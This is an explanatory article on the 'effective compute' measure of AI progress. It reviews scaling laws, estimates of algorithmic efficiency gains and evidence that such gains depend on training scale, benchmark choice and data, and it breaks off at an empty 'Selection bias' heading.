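# Objections to treating algorithmic gains and added compute as interchangeable in "effective compute"

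## What effective compute is and what it assumes

Effective compute is a unit for measuring progress in artificial intelligence. Developers can improve a model by training it with more computation or by finding training methods that get more out of the same computation. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying the amount of computation by a factor for the efficiency of the methods, so a better algorithm counts as extra hardware. Forecasters use the unit to estimate when AI systems will reach given abilities and whether AI could speed up its own development without new chips. Critics object that algorithmic gains cannot be converted into hardware at a fixed rate, and most of their objections concern particular steps in the calculation.

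### Training compute and loss

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOPs) used to train a model. For language models, it can be estimated from N, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D, the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted roughly 2N operations for the model to process one token and about 4N more to work out how to adjust the parameters. That makes about 6N operations per token, so training compute C is about 6ND. Training a model with one billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

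Loss is a model's prediction error. A language model gives a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. No model can bring this to zero, because text is partly unpredictable. Subtracting that floor leaves the reducible loss, R, which falls with training compute roughly as a power law:

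R = k × C^(−α)

Here k is a constant and α is the scaling exponent, which sets how fast the loss falls. Kaplan and colleagues found an exponent of about 0.05 for transformers, the neural network design behind today's language models. They fitted the whole loss, without a floor, but noted that the curve had to flatten out eventually. With an exponent that small, doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3 to 4 percent, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. Plotted with logarithms on both axes, the power law is a straight line with slope −α.

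### The exchange between algorithms and compute

Effective compute, E, is training compute multiplied by an algorithmic efficiency factor, A:

E = A × C

The factor A only has meaning relative to a stated older algorithm, called the reference algorithm, for which A equals 1. Suppose a company trains a new model with 4 times the compute of its last one, using algorithms that are 3 times as efficient. The new run has 12 times the effective compute of the last one, which means the company would have needed 12 times the last model's compute to get the same result with the old algorithms.

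The "3 times" in this example is a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old algorithm needs to match the new one's performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate it. Researchers train a model the old way with compute C and measure its performance, then apply the new technique at the same C and measure again. They then estimate the compute C′ that the old method would need to reach the improved score. The gain is C′/C.

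The third of those quantities is the hardest to measure, since nobody wants to pay for a huge training run with outdated methods. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and often settled for a lower bound on the gain. For instance, Toolformer, a small language model trained to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat the much larger GPT-3 on tests of factual knowledge and mathematics. GPT-3 had used about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain from tools on those tests was more than a factor of 20.

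The exchange is exact when the new algorithm's loss curve is the old one shifted sideways. If the new algorithm needs a third of the compute at every level of loss, then running it with compute C gives the loss that the old one reaches with 3C:

R_new(C) = R_old(3C) = k × (3C)^(−α) = (k × 3^(−α)) × C^(−α)

The better algorithm lowers the constant in front but leaves the exponent unchanged. On logarithmic axes the two curves are therefore parallel lines, with a horizontal gap of log 3 everywhere. With an exponent of 0.05, quadrupling the compute multiplies the reducible loss by 0.933, and the better algorithm multiplies it by 0.947. Together, in either order, they multiply it by 0.883, the same as using 12 times the compute with the old algorithm.

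Real curves need not be parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) therefore defines the compute-equivalent gain as a function f(C), where the old algorithm with compute C performs as well as the new one with compute C/f(C). If the curves are parallel, f is constant, but the paper's experiments found curves that are not parallel. If the old algorithm's performance levels off below what the new one achieves, no amount of compute will let it catch up, and the gain is undefined.

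When the curve shifts, a developer can get the same performance with less compute or better performance with the same compute. Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI points out in the essay *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) that distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, offers only the first option. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with about 3 percent of the training compute. This apparent gain of more than thirtyfold depends on someone having already trained BERT. If the largest existing model used 10^25 training operations, distillation does not give a developer with the same compute a better one.

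### From AlexNet to language models

*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) strongly influenced this way of measuring AI algorithms. It compared how much compute later designs needed to match AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the wave of interest in neural networks in 2012. The target was 79.1 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, where an answer counts as correct if the right label is among the model's five best guesses. Hernandez and Brown trained open-source versions of later classifiers to that accuracy and counted the operations. EfficientNet-b0, from 2019, needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet, with 22 times fewer passes through the training images and half as many operations per pass. Efficiency therefore doubled every 16 months. Hardware improving at the pace of Moore's law would have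 gained a factor of 11 over the same period.

The 44-fold gain depends on how long AlexNet was trained. It was trained for 90 passes through the data but had already reached 78.8 percent accuracy after 62. Hernandez and Brown calculated that if its developers had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold.

They then multiplied the efficiency gain by the growth in training compute. The compute used in the largest AI training runs had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the efficiency gain on their AlexNet test had reached 25-fold by 2018, so they estimated that effective compute had grown 7.5 million-fold. Their comparison was with scaling up 2012 models by adding the parameters, data and tuning that extra compute calls for "but nothing more clever than that". They described this part of the paper as more speculative than the rest.

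For language models the standard estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*. Instead of retraining old models, they collected published results and fitted a statistical model to them. Their data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, with scores on three collections of text, two drawn from Wikipedia and one called Penn Treebank. They started from a loss equation that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues had published in 2022, which splits the error into a part due to the limited size of the model and a part due to limited data:

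L = L₀ + a/N^α + b/D^β

L₀ is the floor that no model can get under, and a, b, α and β are constants (this α applies to parameters, not compute). Ho and colleagues then replaced N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow with the calendar even when the real quantities stay put:

N_eff = N × e^(g_N × (Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D × e^(g_D × (Y − Y₀))

Y is the year of publication, Y₀ a reference year, and g_N and g_D are the yearly rates at which algorithms get more out of each parameter and each token. Since compute is about 6ND, effective compute is about 6 × N_eff × D_eff, and the efficiency factor comes out as

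A = e^((g_N + g_D) × (Y − Y₀))

It depends only on the date. Fitting the model means finding the growth rates that best explain why later models had lower loss than their size and data alone would predict. Ho and colleagues compared about 90 versions of the equation by how well each predicted results left out of the fit. Their preferred version drops the floor L₀ because the data constrained it poorly. In that version, better algorithms alone double effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8 to 9 months, or fell a little less than threefold a year.

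Ho and colleagues extrapolated this rate from 2014 to 2023 to get the headline figure, an efficiency gain of about 22,000 times. That is a little over 14 doublings, which take ten years at 8.4 months each. Gundlach and colleagues, among others, quote the figure for 2012 to 2023, the span of the dataset. Ho and colleagues called the extrapolation naive, and they did not directly observe a gain of that size in their data. Training compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, which would make effective compute 22 billion times larger.

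These numbers cover only pre-training, the long initial phase in which a language model learns from large amounts of text. More recent guesses are higher. In his 2026 essay, Ho put progress at around tenfold a year including later stages of training, with an 80 percent interval from twofold to fiftyfold.

### Why forecasters want a single number

Training compute is itself a product of two things, the money spent on a training run and the number of operations a dollar buys. Effective compute adds research as a third factor:

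E = spending × operations per dollar × A

A forecaster can project each factor separately and multiply the results. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* calculates "physical FLOP" from investment and hardware prices, adjusts it for algorithmic progress to get "effective FLOP", and compares that with the estimated requirement for transformative AI to get a probability for each year.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes several well-known forecasts that share this structure. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much compute it would take to train something comparable to a human brain, and converted expected algorithmic progress into extra training compute. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and Epoch AI's GATE added a feedback loop in which more effective compute lets AI automate more research tasks, and research raises software efficiency.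 This in turn raises effective compute, which is software efficiency multiplied by training compute. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, also estimates the effective compute required for an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. It originally extrapolated from the length of coding tasks that AI systems can complete, and in 2026 it added estimates based on revenue and on how much AI speeds up programmers.

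Effective compute also lets people use past progress to gauge future progress. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), GPT-4 had between 100,000 and a million times the effective training compute of GPT-2, which came out about four years earlier and mostly produced grammatical nonsense. One can then ask what another increase of that size would bring. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* also converts efficiency into time. It estimates that software gains of 6 to 16 factors of ten will still be available after AI has taken over AI research. It treats these as 6 to 16 years' worth of progress, because effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. But that growth came from hardware, spending and algorithms together, whereas the projected gains would come from software alone. The conversion works only if a tenfold gain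 from software advances AI as much as a tenfold gain from all three combined.

### Four assumptions behind the exchange

Treating algorithmic gains and added compute as interchangeable assumes that the efficiency factor is the same at every scale. A threefold gain measured on a run of 10^18 operations must still be threefold at 10^24. Such a gain is called scale-invariant, and this is what parallel curves mean. Ho and colleagues build this assumption into their main equation by making the factor depend only on the date. The equation therefore implies that a student with one graphics card and a company with a data centre both benefit 22,000-fold from the same decade of research.

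The factor must also be the same on every measure of performance. One cannot say how much compute an old algorithm would need to match a new one without choosing a test, so effective compute has no definition without an underlying measure of capability, as the AI Futures Project notes. Hernandez and Brown used accuracy at classifying photographs, while Ho and colleagues used text prediction. Forecasters apply such figures to far broader abilities, including research. Davidson and colleagues warned that a technique with a fivefold gain on one benchmark need not be as useful overall as five times the compute, because extra training compute tends to improve performance generally.

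People who use effective compute to explain past progress need something else as well, which is that credit divides cleanly between algorithms and compute. Taking logarithms makes it look easy:

log E = log A + log C

On a logarithmic scale, a 22,000-fold gain from algorithms and a million-fold gain from compute give compute 58 percent of the total and algorithms 42 percent. This split is meaningful if each factor would have contributed just as much without the other, and if their contributions can be told apart in the historical record. Ho and colleagues concede that separating them is hard, since better algorithms and bigger training runs tended to arrive together. They also tried dividing the credit with Shapley values, which average each cause's contribution over every order of adding the causes. Hernandez and Brown cautioned that even the efficiency gains from different algorithms "may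 compose in a hard to predict, non-linear manner".

The remaining assumption is that algorithms can improve without more compute. In the formula, A and C are separate quantities, and a forecaster can raise one while holding the other still. But C counts only the final training run. Researchers find better algorithms partly by trying them out, and the experiment compute this takes appears nowhere in E = A × C. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses a model in which it is the only input to algorithmic progress. Writing X for experiment compute, the rate of improvement is

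dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × X^λ

where β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, X^λ / A^β. The more efficient algorithms already are, the slower they improve for a given amount of experimentation, which is a way of saying that ideas get harder to find. In this model, holding experiment compute fixed makes algorithmic progress slow down with every gain, and A can keep growing at a steady exponential rate only if experiment compute grows exponentially too.

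## Efficiency gains that change with the size of the training run

If the efficiency factor is the same at every scale, the progress that Ho and colleagues estimated should show up in small training runs as well as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues looked for it in small runs and found very little. The figures below come from the revised version of their paper unless stated otherwise.

They started with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, built from today's standard components. They then replaced its parts one at a time, mostly with older alternatives, and compared how much compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer method of encoding each token's position in the text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.44. A newer activation function (the step that makes the network's response nonlinear) reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and replacing an older rule for adjusting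 parameters during training with AdamW, the usual one, reduced it by a factor of 1.67. The largest single gain, a factor of 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values in a stable range.

Moving from the networks used before Transformers to a modern Transformer improved efficiency by a factor of 7.9, which is less than the product of the separate gains. Published estimates for three improvements that are hard to test in small models (better datasets, better ways of splitting text into tokens, and the mixture-of-experts architecture) raise the total to about 76. The estimate of 22,000 is about 290 times that total.

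### LSTMs and Transformers

Gundlach and colleagues argue that some gains grow with the size of the training run. Their main example is the switch from LSTMs to Transformers. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads text one token at a time and carries a running memory forward. It was a standard design for language models before the Transformer appeared in 2017.

They trained both designs at a range of sizes on C4, a large collection of web text. The Transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 to 20.5 million. The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters, can make or break such a comparison, so they tuned it separately for each design. They then subtracted a floor of 1.9 from the loss and fitted a power law to the best results at each level of compute:

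Transformer: R = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

LSTM: R = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

The Transformer's loss falls faster, so the lines are not parallel. To get the compute-equivalent gain f, set the loss of an LSTM with compute C equal to the loss of a Transformer with compute C/f:

39.7 × C^(−0.067) = 86.2 × (C/f)^(−0.093)

Solving for f gives approximately

f(C) = C^0.28 / 4,200

The power 0.28 is 1 minus the ratio of the scaling exponents, 0.067/0.093. If the exponents were equal, the power would be zero and f would be constant, as the effective compute formula requires.

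There is a further complication. When the curves are not parallel, the gain depends on whose compute is held fixed. One can ask how little compute a Transformer needs to match a given LSTM, which is what f measures, or how much an LSTM would need to match a given Transformer. The fits give these approximate answers:

| Training compute (FLOPs) | Gain if the LSTM has this compute | Gain if the Transformer has this compute |
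|---|---|---|
| 10^16 | 7 | 15 |
| 10^18 | 26 | 90 |
| 10^20 | 93 | 540 |
| 10^22 | 340 | 3,200 |

In the right-hand column, the gain grows as C^0.39, so effective compute measured against an LSTM grows as C^1.39. A developer who trains the same Transformer with ten times the compute gets credit for about 24 times the effective compute without improving the algorithm.

Most of the newer components had little effect on the scaling exponent. An early-style Transformer without four of them had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern version's 0.093. Changing the rule for updating parameters also left the exponent about the same.

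### Dividing compute between model size and data

The other scale-dependent change is a correction to how developers divide compute between model size and training text. Training compute is about 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any increase into size. Under their rule, ten times the compute means 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the tokens. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues found that the two should grow at about the same rate. This rule is called Chinchilla scaling, after the model they trained with it. Later researchers traced the discrepancy to details of Kaplan's experiments, including the small size of the models and the exclusion of some parameters from the count.

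Gundlach and colleagues assumed that Hoffmann's loss equation is correct and calculated how much compute Kaplan's rule wastes. For a training run of 10^24 operations, Kaplan's rule calls for 1.2 trillion parameters and 140 billion tokens, while Hoffmann's equation calls for 41 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens. Dividing compute according to Hoffmann's equation reaches the same loss as the Kaplan model with about 18 times less compute.

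The mistake hardly matters at smaller scales, since the two rules do about equally well near 10^19 operations. The gain is about 1.2 at 10^20 operations and 3.7 at 1.3 × 10^22. (These values come from the paper's full formula. Its simplified version for large runs is too low at 10^23, where it gives 3 instead of 7.) The error lasted two years, perhaps because it had little effect until training runs became very large and because finding it took expensive experiments.

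The calculation's accuracy depends on its assumption about what developers were doing. Nobody knows how many of them followed Kaplan's rule, and any who were already using more data than it recommended had less to gain from the correction.

### The reconstruction for 2023

To compare their results with the estimate of 22,000, Gundlach and colleagues extended their curves to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, their figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the move from LSTMs to Transformers that follow Kaplan's rule gives a factor of 352, and the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7. Everything else gives 2.6, mostly from an assumed factor of 2 for mixture of experts. Multiplied together, these give about 3,360, and the two scale-dependent changes account for 88 percent of that on a logarithmic scale. These factors are for a fixed amount of compute in the newer model, so they correspond to the right-hand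 column of the table.

That leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained, which the paper attributes to better data, other untested innovations or errors in the exponents. But the total is far closer to 22,000 than the small-scale experiments had suggested. At 10^16 operations, the same innovations improve efficiency only about 20-fold. Moore's law would deliver a 32-fold gain in ten years, so on this account a student with one graphics card has gained more from better chips than from better algorithms.

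The first version of the paper gave a total of 6,930, and commentary from before the revision uses the older figures. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), for instance, quotes a 21,400-fold gain between 2017 and 2025 when compute grows as it did historically, and a 155-fold gain when compute stays at 10^18 operations. The contrast between small and large runs remains in the revised version.

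### Progress depends on the reference algorithm

When all gains are scale-invariant, the choice of reference algorithm doesn't affect the growth rate, because an older reference multiplies every efficiency factor by the same amount. With scale-dependent gains, that multiple varies with the size of the training run, so the choice of reference can change the growth rate.

Gundlach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a series of Transformers that use mixture of experts, in which only a few of the network's many sub-networks process each token. Every model in the series uses the same algorithm, and only the compute grows from year to year. The models' efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63 percent a year, but their gain over "dense" Transformers, which use the whole network for every token, stays at a factor of 2.

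Steven Byrnes (2026) makes the same point with a hypothetical history in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Suppose a Transformer is N times as efficient as an LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If the field switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only bought more chips, efficiency measured against LSTMs would still rise tenfold over those seven years. Byrnes argues that this effect explains most of the 8-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found.

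One commenter on the essay doubted that the method would make this error. The dataset contains many Transformers of different sizes and dates, so if later models did no better than earlier ones with the same compute, that should in principle show up in the statistics. The commenter conceded that date and compute rise together so closely in the data that the results are very noisy. The example therefore shows how one old switch can look like continuing progress, but not how much of the measured trend arose that way.

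### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest models in these experiments used roughly 10^17 operations, so the 2023 figures extend the fitted lines by about five orders of magnitude. Anson Ho, in an Epoch AI essay, accepts that scale dependence explains part of the measured progress but calls this extrapolation heroic. The strength of the effect might itself change with scale. He also notes that AI capabilities kept improving over the year before his essay without much growth in training compute. Better data explains this improvement more easily than an old algorithm giving larger gains at larger scale.

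Small errors in the exponents can greatly change the estimated total gain. The Transformer's exponent differs from the LSTM's by 0.026. Gundlach and colleagues varied this gap by 25 percent in either direction while holding the loss at 10^16 operations at its measured value. The total for 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. The top of that range is well above the estimate they set out to explain, and the bottom is a small fraction of it. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in all these variations, so the finding about where the gains came from is more robust than the figure of 3,360.

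The statistical error on the fitted exponents is at most 0.001, much smaller than 25 percent. The greater worry is that the LSTMs were not as good as they could have been. Researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers but have published very little on scaling LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues mostly used settings from a 2017 study, but found that they had to remove dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing it lowered the loss of a small test LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, which on their fitted LSTM curve is equivalent to using about eight times the compute. Another overlooked setting could matter as much, and if it mattered more for large LSTMs than for small ones, correcting it would narrow the gap in slopes too. They also tested a second layer, which made the LSTM worse at every size.

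Earlier studies disagree on whether architecture affects scaling exponents. Joel Hestness and colleagues in 2017, and Yamini Bansal and colleagues in 2022, reported that changing the architecture had little effect. But in 2021 Jasha Droppo and Oguz Elibol found that Transformers scaled more steeply than LSTMs on speech data. Estimates of the Transformer's gain at moderate scales agree to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues put it at about 77-fold for the compute levels of 2017. Ho and colleagues had earlier estimated 60-fold, and another group estimated 20- to 50-fold at around 10^19 operations.

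Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, regard the matter as settled. They write that the experiments show "conclusively" that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by training compute is the wrong model. To show how wrong it could be, they offer an extreme alternative. Writing P for capability, they replace P = A × C with

P = min(A, C) × C

In one model, better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to exploit them. Once algorithmic quality (A) exceeds compute (C), capability stays at C² however good the algorithms become. Researchers may also have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing, in which case a field with fixed compute might find different ones.

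"Conclusively" is fair for the narrow claim that one important algorithmic change had a larger effect in larger runs. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew from 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 to 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The word is too strong for the gains at 10^22 operations, because nobody has trained LSTMs at that scale to check them.

### The 700-fold improvement on GPT-2

Cunningham and colleagues report that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. This widely quoted figure seems to contradict the claim that small models have gained little. GPT-2 was small by current standards and already a Transformer, so neither the growth of training runs nor the switch from LSTMs can explain the reduction.

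But much of the 700-fold gain comes from running the same operations faster, which effective compute does not count as efficiency. In an April note, the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026) traces a figure of 707 to the economist Parker Whitfill, who estimated the total speedup in elapsed time on fixed hardware. That estimate includes techniques that speed up execution on a chip, such as storing numbers with 16 bits and FlashAttention, which reduces slow memory traffic. Whitfill's analysis and a separate one by Gundlach both find that efficiency measured in operations improves about 1.6 to 1.7 times a year. Over seven years that comes to between 27- and 41-fold, leaving a factor of roughly 17 to 26 for faster execution. A July note from METR (2026) qualifies the 700-fold figure with "by some measures".

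Much of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a model with 124 million parameters to a set loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. One of them gained 30 percent just by adopting a newly released software library. Others invented methods that spread beyond the contest, such as the Muon optimizer, which was used to train the much larger models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. METR warns that some tricks may work only at small scale.

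A gain of 27-fold or more at a fixed, small scale is still substantial. It is well below the about 2,000-fold that the standard estimate of threefold a year would give over seven years, but much more than the 1.33-fold that Gundlach and colleagues measured for four post-2017 components combined. Their list stops in 2023 and leaves out Muon, among other things. In an essay on the speedrun, *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026), Gundlach estimates progress with data and model size held fixed at around 1.6-fold a year. So there has been steady algorithmic progress that does not depend on ever larger training runs, though it is slower than the headline figures suggest.

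The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, whom Willison (2026) quotes, reported that the cost of matching GPT-2 had fallen 600-fold, from about $43,000 to $73. His target was a score on 22 tests of knowledge and reasoning. The saving reflects more than better learning algorithms, since it includes cheaper hardware and better training data. Byrnes's rough guess is that learning algorithms account for only a factor of 5.

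### Mixture of experts, data filtering and reinforcement learning

Gundlach and colleagues did not test mixture of experts. They took a gain of 2 from the literature and treated it as constant. Forethought cites two studies that suggest the gain grows with compute. One estimates a gain of 7 over dense models at 10^22 operations, and the other a gain of 20 at 10^20, so they differ widely on its size, but both find that it grows. If that is right, the reconstruction understates how much of past progress depended on scale. The example of zero growth against dense Transformers would also be wrong, because that comparison would show growth too.

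Gains can also shrink as training runs grow. Developers commonly filter low-quality pages out of their training text, which helps when compute is scarce. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, another study that Forethought cites, finds that this benefit declines as compute increases, and that with enough compute it is best not to filter at all. A small experiment would then overstate the value of filtering for a large training run, whereas it would understate the value of a Transformer.

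There is much less evidence for reinforcement learning. To produce today's reasoning models, developers have a model attempt problems whose answers a computer can check, then reinforce the attempts that succeed. A model that almost never succeeds has little to learn from, so the method should work poorly below some scale. Several studies report that small models stop improving at much lower performance than larger models trained for longer. Forethought thinks strong scale dependence is likely but calls the question "deeply uncertain". No one has published a curve showing how the compute-equivalent gain from reinforcement learning changes with training compute. Such a curve would be hard to produce because reinforcement learning comes at the end of a long training process, so its effect depends on earlier choices of data and method. Much of its value also probably lies in how well the model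 handles unfamiliar tasks, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

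## How the estimate depends on the benchmark and the method

The efficiency factor depends on the test, target score, set of models and statistical method that researchers choose, as well as on the size of the training run. Partly because these choices differ, recent estimates of yearly algorithmic progress range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold.

### Benchmarks and thresholds

The choice of target score alone can change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress by a factor of ten. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, estimated how quickly the compute needed to classify ImageNet photographs was falling. It halved every 7.7 months for 60 percent accuracy (counting only the model's first guess), every 6.7 months for 80 percent, and every 0.67 months for 88 percent. Taken literally, the last figure means that the compute needed fell about 250,000-fold a year.

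That absurd figure arises because 88 percent was close to the best score anyone had achieved. Early designs might never reach it with any amount of compute, so the estimate attributes nearly all the improvement to newer algorithms. When the target is easier, older designs can reach it with some extra compute, and the estimated contribution of algorithms is smaller. Hernandez and Brown used an easy target, AlexNet's own score. Erdil and Besiroglu, whose overall estimate is a halving time of nine months, give this as one reason why Hernandez and Brown found 16 months.

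The estimate also depends on the task. Ho and colleagues cite a result in which a Transformer matched an older design at English-to-French translation with 61 times less compute. Using their own data on text prediction, they estimated the Transformer's advantage at a factor of 7.2, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.3 to 46. The older designs in the two comparisons also differ, so the task may not explain the whole gap. (The 60-fold gain that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to Ho and colleagues appears to be the translation figure.)

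Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, applied one method to two tests. Their main dataset covers 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They fitted an equation in which a model's score depends on its training compute, its release period and its developer. The equation uses log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, because a percentage cannot rise past 100. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, ten times the compute added 0.79 to the log-odds. A release in the last of three periods instead of the first added 0.69. The later date was therefore worth as much as multiplying compute by

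10^(0.69/0.79) ≈ 7.5

On MATH Level 5, a set of hard competition problems, the gain was 11-fold. The two periods are a little over a year and a half apart, so the yearly gains are roughly 3.5-fold and 4.5-fold.

The choice of models makes a bigger difference than the choice of test. Mertens and colleagues also published coefficients for 122 models from major developers, and with these the same formula gives a gain of only 2.2. It gives 1.7 for the half of those models with the least compute and 51 for the half with the most. Each half contains only 61 models, so these figures are very imprecise. We would expect this pattern if gains grow with scale, but a different mix of models in each half could also produce it.

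A more direct test for scale dependence was inconclusive. If newer algorithms make extra compute more valuable, the coefficient on compute should rise over time. When Mertens and colleagues let it vary by period, it rose from 0.64 in the first to 0.80 in the last. The increase had a standard error of 0.19, so it is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

### The spread of yearly estimates

Combining many benchmarks reduces the dependence on any one of them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, using the approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, then looked for the values that best reproduced 1,324 known scores. Finally, they related capability to training compute C:

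capability = k × log C + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k). The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within each of three generations of Meta's Llama family, because models of the same generation share their algorithms and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which means the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of about 6 a year.

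Because k sits inside an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. The Llama 2 models alone give a k of 0.20 and a yearly gain of 4, while the Llama 3.1 models give 0.12 and a gain of 20. Other ways of analysing much the same data add to the spread:

| Method | Yearly gain |
|---|---|
| k from Llama models, trend among the most capable models | 6 |
| k from Llama models, trend among the most efficient models | 9 |
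| k from all models, trend among the most capable models | 2.7 |
| k from all models, trend among the most efficient models | 3.5 |
| k and the yearly trend fitted together | 20 |
| Direct comparison of models with similar capability | 10 (range 2 to 400) |

In every version that uses the equation, k is constant over time, which makes the gains scale-invariant by assumption. Ho, Denain and colleagues did not have enough data to test this assumption.

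An index also depends on which benchmarks go into it. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index in September 2026 and led on mathematics, but not on software engineering. An index with more programming tests could rank the models differently, which would change the estimated efficiency gains.

The highest recent estimate appears in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher used a different index, from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. For each level of capability, he measured how fast the smallest amount of compute that had reached it fell over time. Averaging these rates with subjective weights gives 60-fold a year. Anson Ho's essay for Epoch AI lists Scher's median rate as 16-fold and best guess as 20-fold, with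 an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

A commenter on the essay objected that the result depends on including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used enormous compute to make up for inefficient algorithms. Later models could match them with much less compute without improving on the best algorithms of the time. The 60-fold figure may still describe how quickly others catch up with the most capable model, which differs from how quickly the best algorithms improve.

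Several estimates put algorithmic progress at three- or fourfold a year. Steven Byrnes's essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites the well-known figure from Ho and colleagues, a guess of fourfold by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025). The agreement is less reassuring because *The Price of Progress* measures the cost of running models, not training them. It found that the price of a given benchmark performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year, or about threefold after restricting the data to open models and removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The figure from Ho and colleagues has also become more uncertain. A recalculation with updated data, which Ho reports in an essay, gives a 95 percent interval of 1.5-fold to 64-fold a year.

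### Better algorithms or better data

Most of these estimates count better training data as algorithmic progress. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish better data from algorithms that make better use of data.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), an article for the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han measured the effects of data and training recipes separately. They took one published recipe, which covers things like the architecture and the rule for adjusting parameters, and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on the combinations. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, and the datasets from OpenWebText, a collection of pages linked from Reddit, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger and more carefully filtered collection. Loss is not comparable between models trained on different text, so Patel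 and Han used scores on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice. At 10^19 operations, the newest dataset gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a gain of 3.7.

The result for data depends heavily on those tests. The Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, did worse than the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han think this is because the tests use ordinary English prose, so code and legal text help little. A programming test might well reverse the order. Gundlach and colleagues also cite a study using 10^20 to 10^22 operations in which most older web datasets were within a factor of 3 of one another in efficiency.

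The gains from data and recipes were nearly additive in score. At 3.16 × 10^18 operations, assigning each recipe and each dataset a fixed number of points accounts for 88 percent of the variation in scores. But gains that add in score do not necessarily multiply in compute. If the two compute-equivalent gains multiplied, the total would be about 44-fold. The measured joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years.

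Additivity also doesn't show that either gain is independent of compute, since all the scores in that comparison come from a single level of compute. Patel and Han think both gains may change with scale. They expect filtering to matter less for large models and recipe changes to matter more, because researchers made many of those changes to keep large training runs stable.

Whether the efficiency factor should include data matters for forecasts. Most of the datasets in the experiment are selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and choosing more carefully from a fixed stock can bring only limited gains. Developers can buy new data, but then some of the "algorithmic" gain comes from spending. They can also have a large model write training text for a smaller one, but then the small model's apparent efficiency depends on compute that went into the large one, as with distillation.

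### Selection bias

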